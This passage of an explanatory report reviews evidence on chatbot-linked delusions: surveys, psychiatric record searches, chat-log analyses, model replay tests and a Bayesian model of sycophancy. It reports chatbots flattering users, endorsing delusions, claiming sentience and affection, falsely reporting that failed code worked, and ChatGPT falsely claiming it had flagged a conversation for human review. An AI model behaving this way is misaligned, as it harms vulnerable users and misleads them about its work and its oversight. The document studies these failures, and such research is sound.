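Only 86 of the reports give the month the harm began, and most of those harms began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the cluster may reflect changes to ChatGPT, since OpenAI released its over-flattering update to GPT-4o and extended the chatbot's memory that April. Alternatively, they suggest it may simply reflect the growing number of people using chatbots.

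The memory change fits the length of the cluster better than the short-lived update does. The growth in users would explain the rise but not a fall after September, when use was still growing. However, the survey's dates could have produced a fall. The form opened in August 2025 and closed on 2 February 2026, and people often need months to recognise what has happened to them, so someone whose trouble began in November might not have been ready to report it by February. Researchers would need the number of new cases per million users of each model version to choose between these explanations, and nobody has published it.

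### Occupation and education

The study reports no results by occupation or education, and the form for relatives and friends had no questions about either. Employment status is known for 53 of the 185 people, 47 of whom had a job. Depending on how many of the other 132 had jobs, the employed share could be anywhere from 25% to 97%. Even the exact share would not show how many were professionals, since "employed" covers cashiers as well as surgeons.

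Thirty reports mention work or education as a reason for using a chatbot, but the published table combines the two, so an engineer checking a design is counted with a teenager doing homework. The survey cannot show whether professionals are over- or under-represented among those harmed.

### Patient records

Clinical records avoid one problem with the survey, because the patients did not volunteer to report harm from a chatbot. Østergaard's group at Aarhus searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), the researchers searched more than ten million notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two of the researchers read each one to judge what the chatbot use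 had led to.

Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients. Delusions worsened in 11 of them. In six cases, the chatbot appeared to worsen suicidal thoughts or the patient asked it about methods of self-injury, and five patients with eating disorders used it to count calories obsessively. Another 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

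Eleven patients out of 54,000 is about one in 5,000, but this is not a psychiatric patient's actual risk. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search missed patients who never mentioned them. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and attributes part of the increase over time to growing awareness among staff. He also says it is difficult to prove that the chatbots caused the harm. The search ended in June 2025, so it covered only the first half of the period in which most of the survey's dated cases began.

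*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger search, which covered the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the notes for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, which left 73. Of these, 17 used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. In the remaining 28, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse.

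The researchers sorted those 28 cases by what the chatbot had contributed. In 18, it amplified the patient's existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six, it became the subject of the delusion. Only three were "catalyst" cases, in which chatbot use brought on symptoms in someone previously healthy.

One result seems to conflict with this. Seventeen of the 28 patients (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users. But most of those 17 patients had been ill before. Twenty-four of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients did. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness are especially vulnerable to a validating chatbot. It is also possible that clinicians ask more about recent habits when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time.

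The 28 patients are 0.013% of those who received mental health care at Vanderbilt. This search, like the Danish one, could find only what clinicians had written down. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a psychologist at the same centre who reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of them had no history of mental illness. Some of the seven may be among the 28, but if one clinician saw that many in a year, the records of the whole centre probably miss others.

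By design, both searches exclude professionals who lose money on a worthless project without becoming ill, and those people matter most to the question of whether expertise protects against harm.

### Estimates for all users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates that the first figure represents roughly 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. It also notes that the figure does not separate delusions that developed with a chatbot from psychosis in general. The figure could include someone who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and mentions their voices to ChatGPT.

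Some of the 560,000 may not be ill. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detection system catches four-fifths of them (0.04% of all users) and wrongly flags 0.03% of the rest. It would flag 0.07% of users in total, and three of every seven people flagged would be healthy, even though the system classifies 99.97% of healthy users correctly.

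The estimate is from October 2025, and OpenAI has not clearly replaced it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rate.

Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, including 0.01% for the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The resemblance means little because the figures measure different things. Theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, and it requires a diagnosis and a clinician's note about chatbot use. OpenAI's figures are shares of users and messages in the general public, and require only that a system flag a conversation.

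Surveys can reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist. Buck and Maheux (2026) questioned about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They used a standard questionnaire to divide respondents into groups at elevated and low risk of psychosis. A high score is a reason for a clinical assessment but is not itself a diagnosis. Among respondents who had used AI chatbots, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used them several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group.

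The participants also said whether they agreed with statements that resemble delusions, including one that AI could reveal that they were "a special, unique, or powerful person". In the elevated-risk group 28.2% agreed with that statement, compared with 8.8% in the low-risk group. But the low-risk group was two and a half times as large, so it supplied 53 of the 121 people who agreed, or 44%. Agreeing with such a statement in a survey is very different from holding a fixed belief, and some people may have meant only that a chatbot had cheered them up. Still, a group with a third of the risk can contribute nearly half of the cases if it is large enough.

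### Why a count of professionals is not enough

Professionals can make up a substantial share of cases even when their expertise protects them well. In an invented example, 10,000 people use chatbots heavily, of whom 4,000 are professionals and 6,000 are not. In a given year, 1% of the non-professionals fall into a delusional spiral, which makes 60 cases. Expertise halves the risk, so 0.5% of the professionals do, which makes 20 cases. Professionals then account for 20 of the 80 cases, or 25%.

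In general, let p be the professionals' share of heavy users and r their risk divided by the risk that other heavy users run. Their share of the cases, s, is then

s = pr / (pr + 1 − p).

If professionals make up 40% of users and are half as likely as other users to be harmed, they make up 25% of the cases, or 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6). If expertise gave no protection, they would make up 40% of the cases.

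Professional victims turn up either way, so a list of them rules out complete immunity, where r would be zero, but not partial protection. To measure partial protection, researchers have to know p as well as s, because the same share of cases can mean opposite things:

| Professionals among heavy users (invented) | Professionals among cases (invented) | Their risk compared with other heavy users |
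|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | One third higher |
| 40% | 25% | Half |
| 60% | 25% | Less than a quarter |

The Human Line survey has too little employment data to give the professionals' share of cases, and it has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. A follow-up survey could obtain that share by asking for occupation and education on both forms. A comparison would require asking the same questions of ordinary heavy users. Even then, any reluctance among professionals to come forward would distort their measured share of cases.

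### Prior illness and intelligence

These data support the user-deficit account where illness is concerned. More than half of the people who reported their own harm had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Only three of the 28 Vanderbilt cases involved someone previously healthy, and young Americans at elevated risk of psychosis had more delusion-like experiences with chatbots. These results agree with the rough picture from Alexander's readers, who reported few cases of full psychosis without a known risk factor.

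The clinical figures exaggerate the point, because a search of psychiatric records will mostly find psychiatric patients. Within the Vanderbilt records, a long psychiatric history did not distinguish the patients harmed by chatbots. They were less likely than the neutral users to have been in a psychiatric hospital before (57.1% against 82.4%), though with so few patients the difference could be due to chance. In the Human Line survey, 43 of the 95 people who wrote about themselves had no recorded earlier diagnosis. The raters suspected a new mental illness in 83 of all 185 reports, but this number is rough because they agreed poorly (kappa 0.35).

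It is also unclear whether prior illness makes a person more receptive to validation or leads them to spend more time with a chatbot, which then harms them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that vulnerability drives heavy use and that heavy use then makes the illness worse. Surveys that question people only once cannot establish whether the illness or the heavy use came first. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor told Scientific American that AI can start the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. If she is right, prior vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour are both causes, even if many of the people harmed had earlier diagnoses.

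None of these studies reports a measure of intelligence or gullibility, or compares people by education, so they can neither support nor refute the claim that victims are unintelligent. Loss of insight is a symptom of illness and can affect very able people, so the 75 reports that mention it are not evidence of generally poor reasoning.

Only individual case reports mention patients' abilities. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer with a first episode of psychosis, no psychiatric history and a consistent record of academic and professional success. Her clinicians describe her as highly intelligent and perfectionistic, though not on the basis of a test. They suggest that her habit of structured, logical problem-solving may have made her delusions more systematic. If they are right, she built a coherent explanation around a false belief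 partly by using the skill that made her good at her job.

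## Chat logs and replayed conversations: what happens over weeks of use

Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose story ended James's attempt to free a "digital God", gave journalists his entire ChatGPT history. Such a log preserves what the chatbot wrote, which surveys and clinical notes rarely do. In May 2025 Brooks, who was 47, spent about 300 hours over 21 days on a supposed mathematical discovery. He wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the same transcript in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

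The conversation began when Brooks's son showed him a video about the digits of pi and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. During the discussion, he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the point where the replies turned from straightforward to flattering. By midnight, eight hours after the first question, ChatGPT had called one of his vague ideas revolutionary. Brooks had not finished high school and was sceptical, so he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy".

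Within a week, Brooks had named the chatbot Lawrence and was paying for a subscription. ChatGPT told him that his theory, in which numbers change over time, could help with logistics, astronomy and cryptography. When he asked for proof, it wrote real programs to attack the encryption that protects global payments. These made little progress, but ChatGPT falsely reported success. Brooks now believed that he had to prevent a disaster. His skills as a recruiter gave him no way to judge the claim, but they helped him spread it. He contacted security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, with messages that ChatGPT drafted.

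People with the relevant training reacted differently. The newspaper showed the work to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who noticed that it blurred the technical and informal meanings of the same words, which he called a red flag. The only expert who answered Brooks's messages, a mathematician at a US federal agency, asked for proof of the supposed security flaws. These reactions are good evidence that domain expertise helps people judge a claim they are seeing for the first time, but they don't show how a mathematician would have fared after three weeks of the same conversation.

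It is also unclear how ill Brooks was. He had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and noted that he was sleeping little and using cannabis. His therapist, who met him after the belief had collapsed, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### Fifty reality checks

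Brooks doubted the discovery throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. It reassured him every time. Asking so often suggests he wasn't gullible, but he was checking the claim with the same system that had produced it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why the answers were worth so little:

odds after = odds before × P(reassurance | sound) / P(reassurance | worthless).

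The fraction is the probability of the reassurance if the idea is sound, divided by its probability if the idea is worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cryptographer endorses 80% of sound methods and 2% of worthless ones. One endorsement then multiplies the odds by 40, and four independent endorsements would raise them from one in a million to better than two to one. If a chatbot endorses sound and worthless methods equally often, the fraction is 1, and even fifty endorsements leave the odds unchanged. Brooks had come to trust ChatGPT through years of recipes and everyday advice, so he could easily mistake its reassurance for the kind a cryptographer would give.

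The checks failed in other ways too. When Brooks asked for a technical test, ChatGPT both ran the test and reported the result. When experts did not reply, it told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. His best friend, Louis, wrote "You might be onto something!" after seeing a screenshot, and was drawn in too. But Louis was judging what the chatbot had written, and he had no more training than Brooks. A real outside check would have given Brooks encrypted text whose contents he did not know, to see whether his method could recover them.

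Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after consulting a different chatbot. When ChatGPT told him once more that "the work is sound", he described the whole project to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini answered that the chance the discovery was real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT with this, and after a long exchange it said that the discovery was not real.

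Gemini may have been no better than ChatGPT at resisting such a conversation. The newspaper gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the transcript, each with fewer than 20 messages, and had them write the next reply. Wherever they joined the conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. When Gemini helped him, it had received only a summary, which presented his claims all at once. A chatbot new to the conversation may be less useful to a consultant with a weak but plausible business plan, because a summary of that plan would not look absurd.

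ChatGPT also gave false information about its own safeguards. When Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". He asked whether that was true, and it replied that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had raised another one manually. Hours later it wrote that the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can neither start a human review nor detect whether automatic flags exist. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who explained in their first personal reply how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

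Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Software could therefore detect the pattern, but this did not help Brooks at the time. According to DT Next, ChatGPT acknowledged his distress only after the belief had collapsed and he had told it how badly he felt.

### What nineteen sets of chat logs contain

One transcript cannot show whether Brooks's experience was typical. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, some of whom had appeared in the press. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so a delusional spiral often ran across many chats. About half of the logs included new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about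 half included discussions of whether AI is sentient.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming to be sentient. Because they could not read every message, they had a Gemini model score each one from 0 to 10 for every code, using the three preceding messages as context. They counted a code as present if its score was above a set threshold, usually seven. They then checked 560 messages by hand, 20 for each code, half of which the model had marked as matches. The model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.57 between the model and the raters and 0.61 among the raters, so the model was nearly as consistent with them as they were with each other.

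Some results were well below that average. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, as ChatGPT did when it promised to report itself, the model's kappa was only 0.08, barely better than chance. The researchers therefore recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for finding messages for people to check. They read every match for the rarest and most serious codes, and confirmed 69 of the 81 user messages that the model had marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 it had marked as violent.

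The chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages. It told one user that a design change was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". A consultant with a start-up might hear something similar elsewhere, and the claim contains nothing supernatural that might arouse suspicion. The chatbot also restated what the user had said in 36.3% of messages. It often rephrased a remark, extended it and declared the extended version important, so the user received a larger, better-worded idea as if it had been their own. Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another, so the lower figure is safer.

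These shares describe conversations that went wrong. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Grand praise might be nearly as common in the chats of an engineer who brainstorms for fun and never acts on it. Only four of the 19 people supplied demographic details, and the study does not report occupations, so it cannot show whether chatbots flatter experts less or whether experts discount the flattery.

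### Affection, sentience and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also asked which messages came before long stretches of further conversation. They compared the logarithm of the number of messages remaining after messages with and without a given code, adjusting for how far through the conversation each message came. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, it was more than 50% longer. Ascribing grand significance was also among the seven codes most strongly linked to longer conversations.

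Loneliness could produce the same numbers even if the chatbot's declarations did nothing to keep people talking. For example, a user might have ten-message exchanges about recipes and 200-message conversations late at night when they are lonely, with affection appearing only in the late-night ones. Halfway through, an affectionate message would have about 100 messages still to come, while a message about recipes would have five. Loneliness would have led to both the affection and the length, so removing the affection might not make the conversations any shorter.

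The influence could also run the other way, since a user who is already attached is more likely to prompt the chatbot to declare affection. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The logs make the chatbot's influence on users plausible but cannot establish it. An experiment that randomly varied whether a chatbot expressed affection could separate these explanations.

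### How user and chatbot sustain a false belief

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), many of them the same researchers, studied how users and chatbots influence each other, using 390,447 messages from 19 people's chat logs. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did, compared with 15.3% of the users'. This difference does not show that the chatbots led, because a chatbot that only elaborated on its user's ideas could also endorse delusions more often than the user did.

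The researchers therefore built a model in which every delusional message leaves an influence that fades. For a chatbot message, the model has this form:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂.

Here α is the chatbot's baseline, z₁ the influence left over from the user's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ the influence left over from the chatbot's own. Each β measures how strongly that influence counts. Each z jumps when a new delusional message arrives and then shrinks by a fixed proportion with every turn. A matching equation covers the user's messages, so there are four paths of influence:

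| Path | Initial strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the same user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to the same chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's effect on the chatbot is by far the strongest at first, but more than three-quarters of it is gone after one more turn. The chatbot's effect on itself starts out weaker but lasts longer, so it builds up. The half-lives imply that if a chatbot endorses the delusion in every reply, the accumulated effect on its own later replies levels off at about four times that of one endorsement. If a user endorses the delusion in every message, the accumulated effect on the chatbot is only about 1.3 times that of one message. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's effect on itself was the largest of the four,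 and roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse the delusion.

This may explain why Brooks's checks failed. By the fiftieth time he asked, the conversation contained many earlier assurances, and each made another more likely. Mehta and colleagues point out that this differs from the usual sycophancy because the chatbot is agreeing with its own earlier answers. A user who becomes cautious may therefore not get a cautious answer, however sharp the question. That would apply to an auditor as much as to a recruiter, unless the auditor took the question elsewhere.

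To test whether the chatbot influenced the user, the researchers removed that path from the model and fitted it again. The fit became far worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom), which counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo beliefs that would have developed anyway. But the test only shows that a chatbot's earlier messages help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Something outside the log, such as a week without sleep, could affect both the user's and the chatbot's messages. So could the topic, since both will sound more delusional while discussing the delusion than while discussing something else.

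The labels may inflate the model's estimate of influence. The program that assigned them saw the three messages before each one, so a delusional message could make the messages after it look delusional too. About a quarter of the chatbot messages and a third of the user messages it flagged would not have been flagged by most human raters. The labels also record what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. Inducing delusions in volunteers would settle the question of cause but would be unethical.

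### Replaying one long conversation

Researchers can experiment on chatbots without putting anyone at risk if they give different models the same conversation and compare their next replies. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, did this with five models in December 2025. One of the researchers had played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot was running GPT-5, the less validating successor to GPT-4o, but by the end it had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and begun helping Lee log evidence.

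Each model then received new messages from Lee with no conversation history, the first 50 turns, or all 116. In one message he proposed stopping his psychiatric medication, and in another he proposed cutting off his family. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and on safe behaviour, such as challenging the delusion or suggesting outside help.

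| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risky even with no history; no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o (2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
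| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns and stayed high |

The same conversation history made GPT-4o and Gemini riskier but Claude and GPT-5.2 safer. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's statements as philosophy or metaphor. After 50 turns, the conversation contained evidence that he was in trouble, and GPT-5.2 refused to help him test the simulation. With the full history, it apologised for not having redirected him earlier. Long conversations therefore do not have to end in agreement, and the outcome depends partly on how a company has trained its model.

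One of the messages was a reality check much like Brooks's, in which Lee wondered whether he was unwell. GPT-4o assured him that "we are on the right track". In another, the model was told that the conversation was a test and asked to assess its own conduct. GPT-4o defended itself, while Gemini replied that it had "reinforced, and systematized the delusions". Gemini could identify the harm when the question came from outside Lee's story, but within the story it mostly argued on Lee's terms. For example, it urged him to keep taking his medication because this would protect his ability to notice glitches in the simulation.

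*Lost in Delusion* (2026) found a similar gap with simulated users whose distress grew over a conversation. Models detected the distress about equally well whether or not the user was also delusional. But as the distress became severe, some smaller open models, including OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, intervened far less often with the delusional users.

The Lee experiment is small. It uses one invented conversation and usually one reply per model to each message. Only 12 messages went to every model at all three lengths. When the researchers had Grok answer a veiled message about suicide five more times, it encouraged the idea in four replies and hedged in one. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) objects that the script varied with the chatbot's replies and that the AI was not an object of the delusion. The second objection seems overstated, since Lee's chatbot claims to be an emerging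 mind and he increasingly depends on it.

Nicholls and colleagues also accessed the models through developer interfaces, where they can behave differently than in the apps most people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared developer interfaces with apps in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In their notes, raters mostly described GPT-4o feeding a user's delusions and GPT-5 suggesting help, though one rater praised GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app for calming the user and encouraging sleep.

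### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, uses 589 passages of up to 20 messages from the real chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. At each user message, the tested model received the original passage up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers left that reply out of later turns, so every model was tested on the same conversation. GPT-5.1 scored the replies against 16 of the codes from the earlier log study.

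In the table, each figure is the percentage of replies that showed the behaviour, in passages the researchers had chosen because the original chatbot showed it:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Ascribes grand significance | Praises or encourages | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.8 | 97.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 45.1 | 88.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
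| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 73.8 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 54.5 | 86.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 82.8 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 76.6 | 37.4 |

The second row is a fairer starting point than the first, which makes later models look better than they are. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet when the researchers ran it again on the same passages, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. This is partly because they had picked passages where the chatbot behaved especially badly, and a second attempt at any such passage will usually be milder. The replay also lacked features of the app, such as memory of other conversations, which may have made the original replies worse.

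OpenAI's models improved greatly, but not steadily. The older GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies, GPT-4o in 36.7%, GPT-4.1 in 32.1% and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. The rate for Google's main model fell from 59.8% to 32.1% between versions 2.5 and 3.1, while the rate for its cheaper Flash-Lite model rose from 47.7% to 61.9%. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o did. Anthropic's three models had similar rates, from 12% to 15%, though the largest, Opus 4.7, expressed affection more often than the smallest. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before it answered made no clear difference.

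These models were all available by May 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the ranking may have changed. The judge, GPT-5.1, comes from the same company as the best-scoring model, which might have raised that model's score. But in earlier checks, GPT-5.1 agreed with human raters about as well as a Gemini model did. The direction of the main comparisons also stayed the same when the researchers left out any one of the 18 people.

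For a professional with an ordinary bad project, how often a model praises the user may matter more than how often it endorses delusions. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, but it praised or encouraged the user in 61.7% of its replies to the passages chosen for praise. Some of that was surely harmless, since encouraging a distressed person to rest would also count. But these tests reward a model for recognising that a user has lost touch with reality, and a plan for software that no hospital will buy is not a sign of that. A model could do very well on the tests and still tell a consultant that such a plan is promising.

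Even GPT-5.4 did worse as conversations grew longer. Among its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers placed 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before each passage. Every extra 100 messages raised the chatbot's delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and its expressions of affection or special connection by about six, after the researchers adjusted for how often it had already behaved that way. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

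This seems to conflict with the Lee experiment, in which GPT-5.2 became safer as the history grew. The two tests used different models and judges, and they also varied length differently. Lee's first 50 turns gave the model its first evidence that something was wrong, whereas the passages in *DelusionEval* already contained such evidence and the extra messages only added more of the same relationship. A model might become safer as evidence that a user is in trouble first appears, then gradually become less safe. The small drop in Claude's safety score between 50 and 116 turns fits that pattern, though it could easily be chance. None of these tests comes close to the length of Brooks's transcript, which runs to more than 5,000 exchanges.

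## Models and theories: why a careful reasoner can still be misled

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations between a chatbot and their ideal Bayesian, who reasons flawlessly from whatever she assumes about it, and tracked how her beliefs changed. The conversations concern a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, which in truth they are. The user starts undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

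1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so and a 30% chance of saying the opposite.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence, like two headlines from that day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
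3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it acts sycophantically and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user applies Bayes' rule to the report, and the next round starts from her new belief.

The parameter π is the sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which leading models of the time had rates of roughly 50% to 70%. They tried eleven values of π from 0 to 1, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value, and counted how many conversations made the user 99% certain of the falsehood.

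They also varied the chatbot and the user. One chatbot could invent evidence, while the other could only choose which true evidence to report. An unaware user assumed every reply was impartial. An aware user knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out π and the fact together.

| | Chatbot can invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware user | Spirals increase significantly from π = 0.1 and reach 50% at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but still a significant increase from π = 0.1 |
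| Aware user | Far fewer spirals; significantly above the impartial rate only for π from 0.1 to 0.5 | Far fewer than for unaware users, but significantly above the impartial rate from π = 0.2, and more than with the inventing chatbot |

With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), spirals are very rare, though a run of misleading evidence occasionally produces one by chance. At π = 1, a chatbot that invents evidence passes on no real evidence. It repeats the user's own opinions to her as if they were new information, and she is equally likely to become certain of the truth or the falsehood, depending largely on what she said first.

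To separate the effect of flattery from that of invention, Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user said. Among unaware users, it caused fewer spirals than the flattering chatbot at every π above zero. At π = 1, the calculated share of users who reach false certainty within 100 rounds is about 23% with random invention and 50% with flattering invention. The flattering chatbot does more damage because each step towards the falsehood makes the user more likely to voice it, and therefore more likely to receive support for it.

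### How many agreeable replies it takes

The probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 determine how fast certainty builds up. A report that points to the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is not, since 3/5 divided by 2/5 is 1.5. Each such report therefore multiplies the unaware user's odds by 1.5, and each contrary report divides them by 1.5. If n is the number of confirming reports minus the number of contrary ones, then

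odds of the falsehood = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ.

Suppose the falsehood is that hospitals will buy a new scheduling tool. Certainty of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. An undecided user starts at 1 to 1, and each net confirmation multiplies the odds by 1.5. The user needs 12 to reach 99%, because 1.5¹¹ is only about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. The last column of the table, calculated with the same probabilities, assumes a chatbot that validates every opinion and can invent evidence.

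| Starting belief in the false idea | Starting odds | Net confirmations needed | Chance of reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 17 | About 0.02% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 12 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 8 | About 99% |

The chances differ much more than the numbers of confirmations do, because belief also affects what the user says. Someone who gives the tool a 10% chance mostly voices doubts, while a consultant who is 80% sure mostly voices enthusiasm, and the chatbot validates either one. It therefore makes confident experts more sure whether they are right or wrong, and those who are wrong about a cherished project become sure of the mistake within a short conversation.

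Domain expertise protects the simulated user only through her initial belief. Chandra and colleagues found that a higher initial belief in the truth reduced spirals in every condition. But professionals can be confident in a project because they have spent two years on it, and in the simulation that confidence counts as much as confidence based on knowledge.

### Why selected truths mislead

An impartial chatbot reports a misleading piece of evidence in 40% of rounds. When the user states the false claim, a sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts can support her whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence is misleading, which happens in 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of rounds. The user is misled because she assumes the chatbot picked the fact at random, rather than to please her.

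How convinced she already is determines whether the average reply moves her towards the truth or away from it. If she believes the falsehood with probability p, an inventing chatbot supports it in a share πp + 0.4(1 − π) of rounds. For a truthful chatbot, the share is π(0.16 + 0.48p) + 0.4(1 − π). When the share exceeds one half, the average reply moves her away from the truth. The table gives the value of p above which this happens.

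| Sycophancy rate (π) | Turning point, chatbot that can invent | Turning point, chatbot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | None |
| 0.4 | 65% | None |
| 0.6 | 57% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 71% |

At π = 0.6, the consultant who is 80% sure of her tool is well past the turning point with a chatbot that invents facts, but just short of it with a truthful one. Some users spiral even where there is no turning point, because they happen to get a long run of misleading facts.

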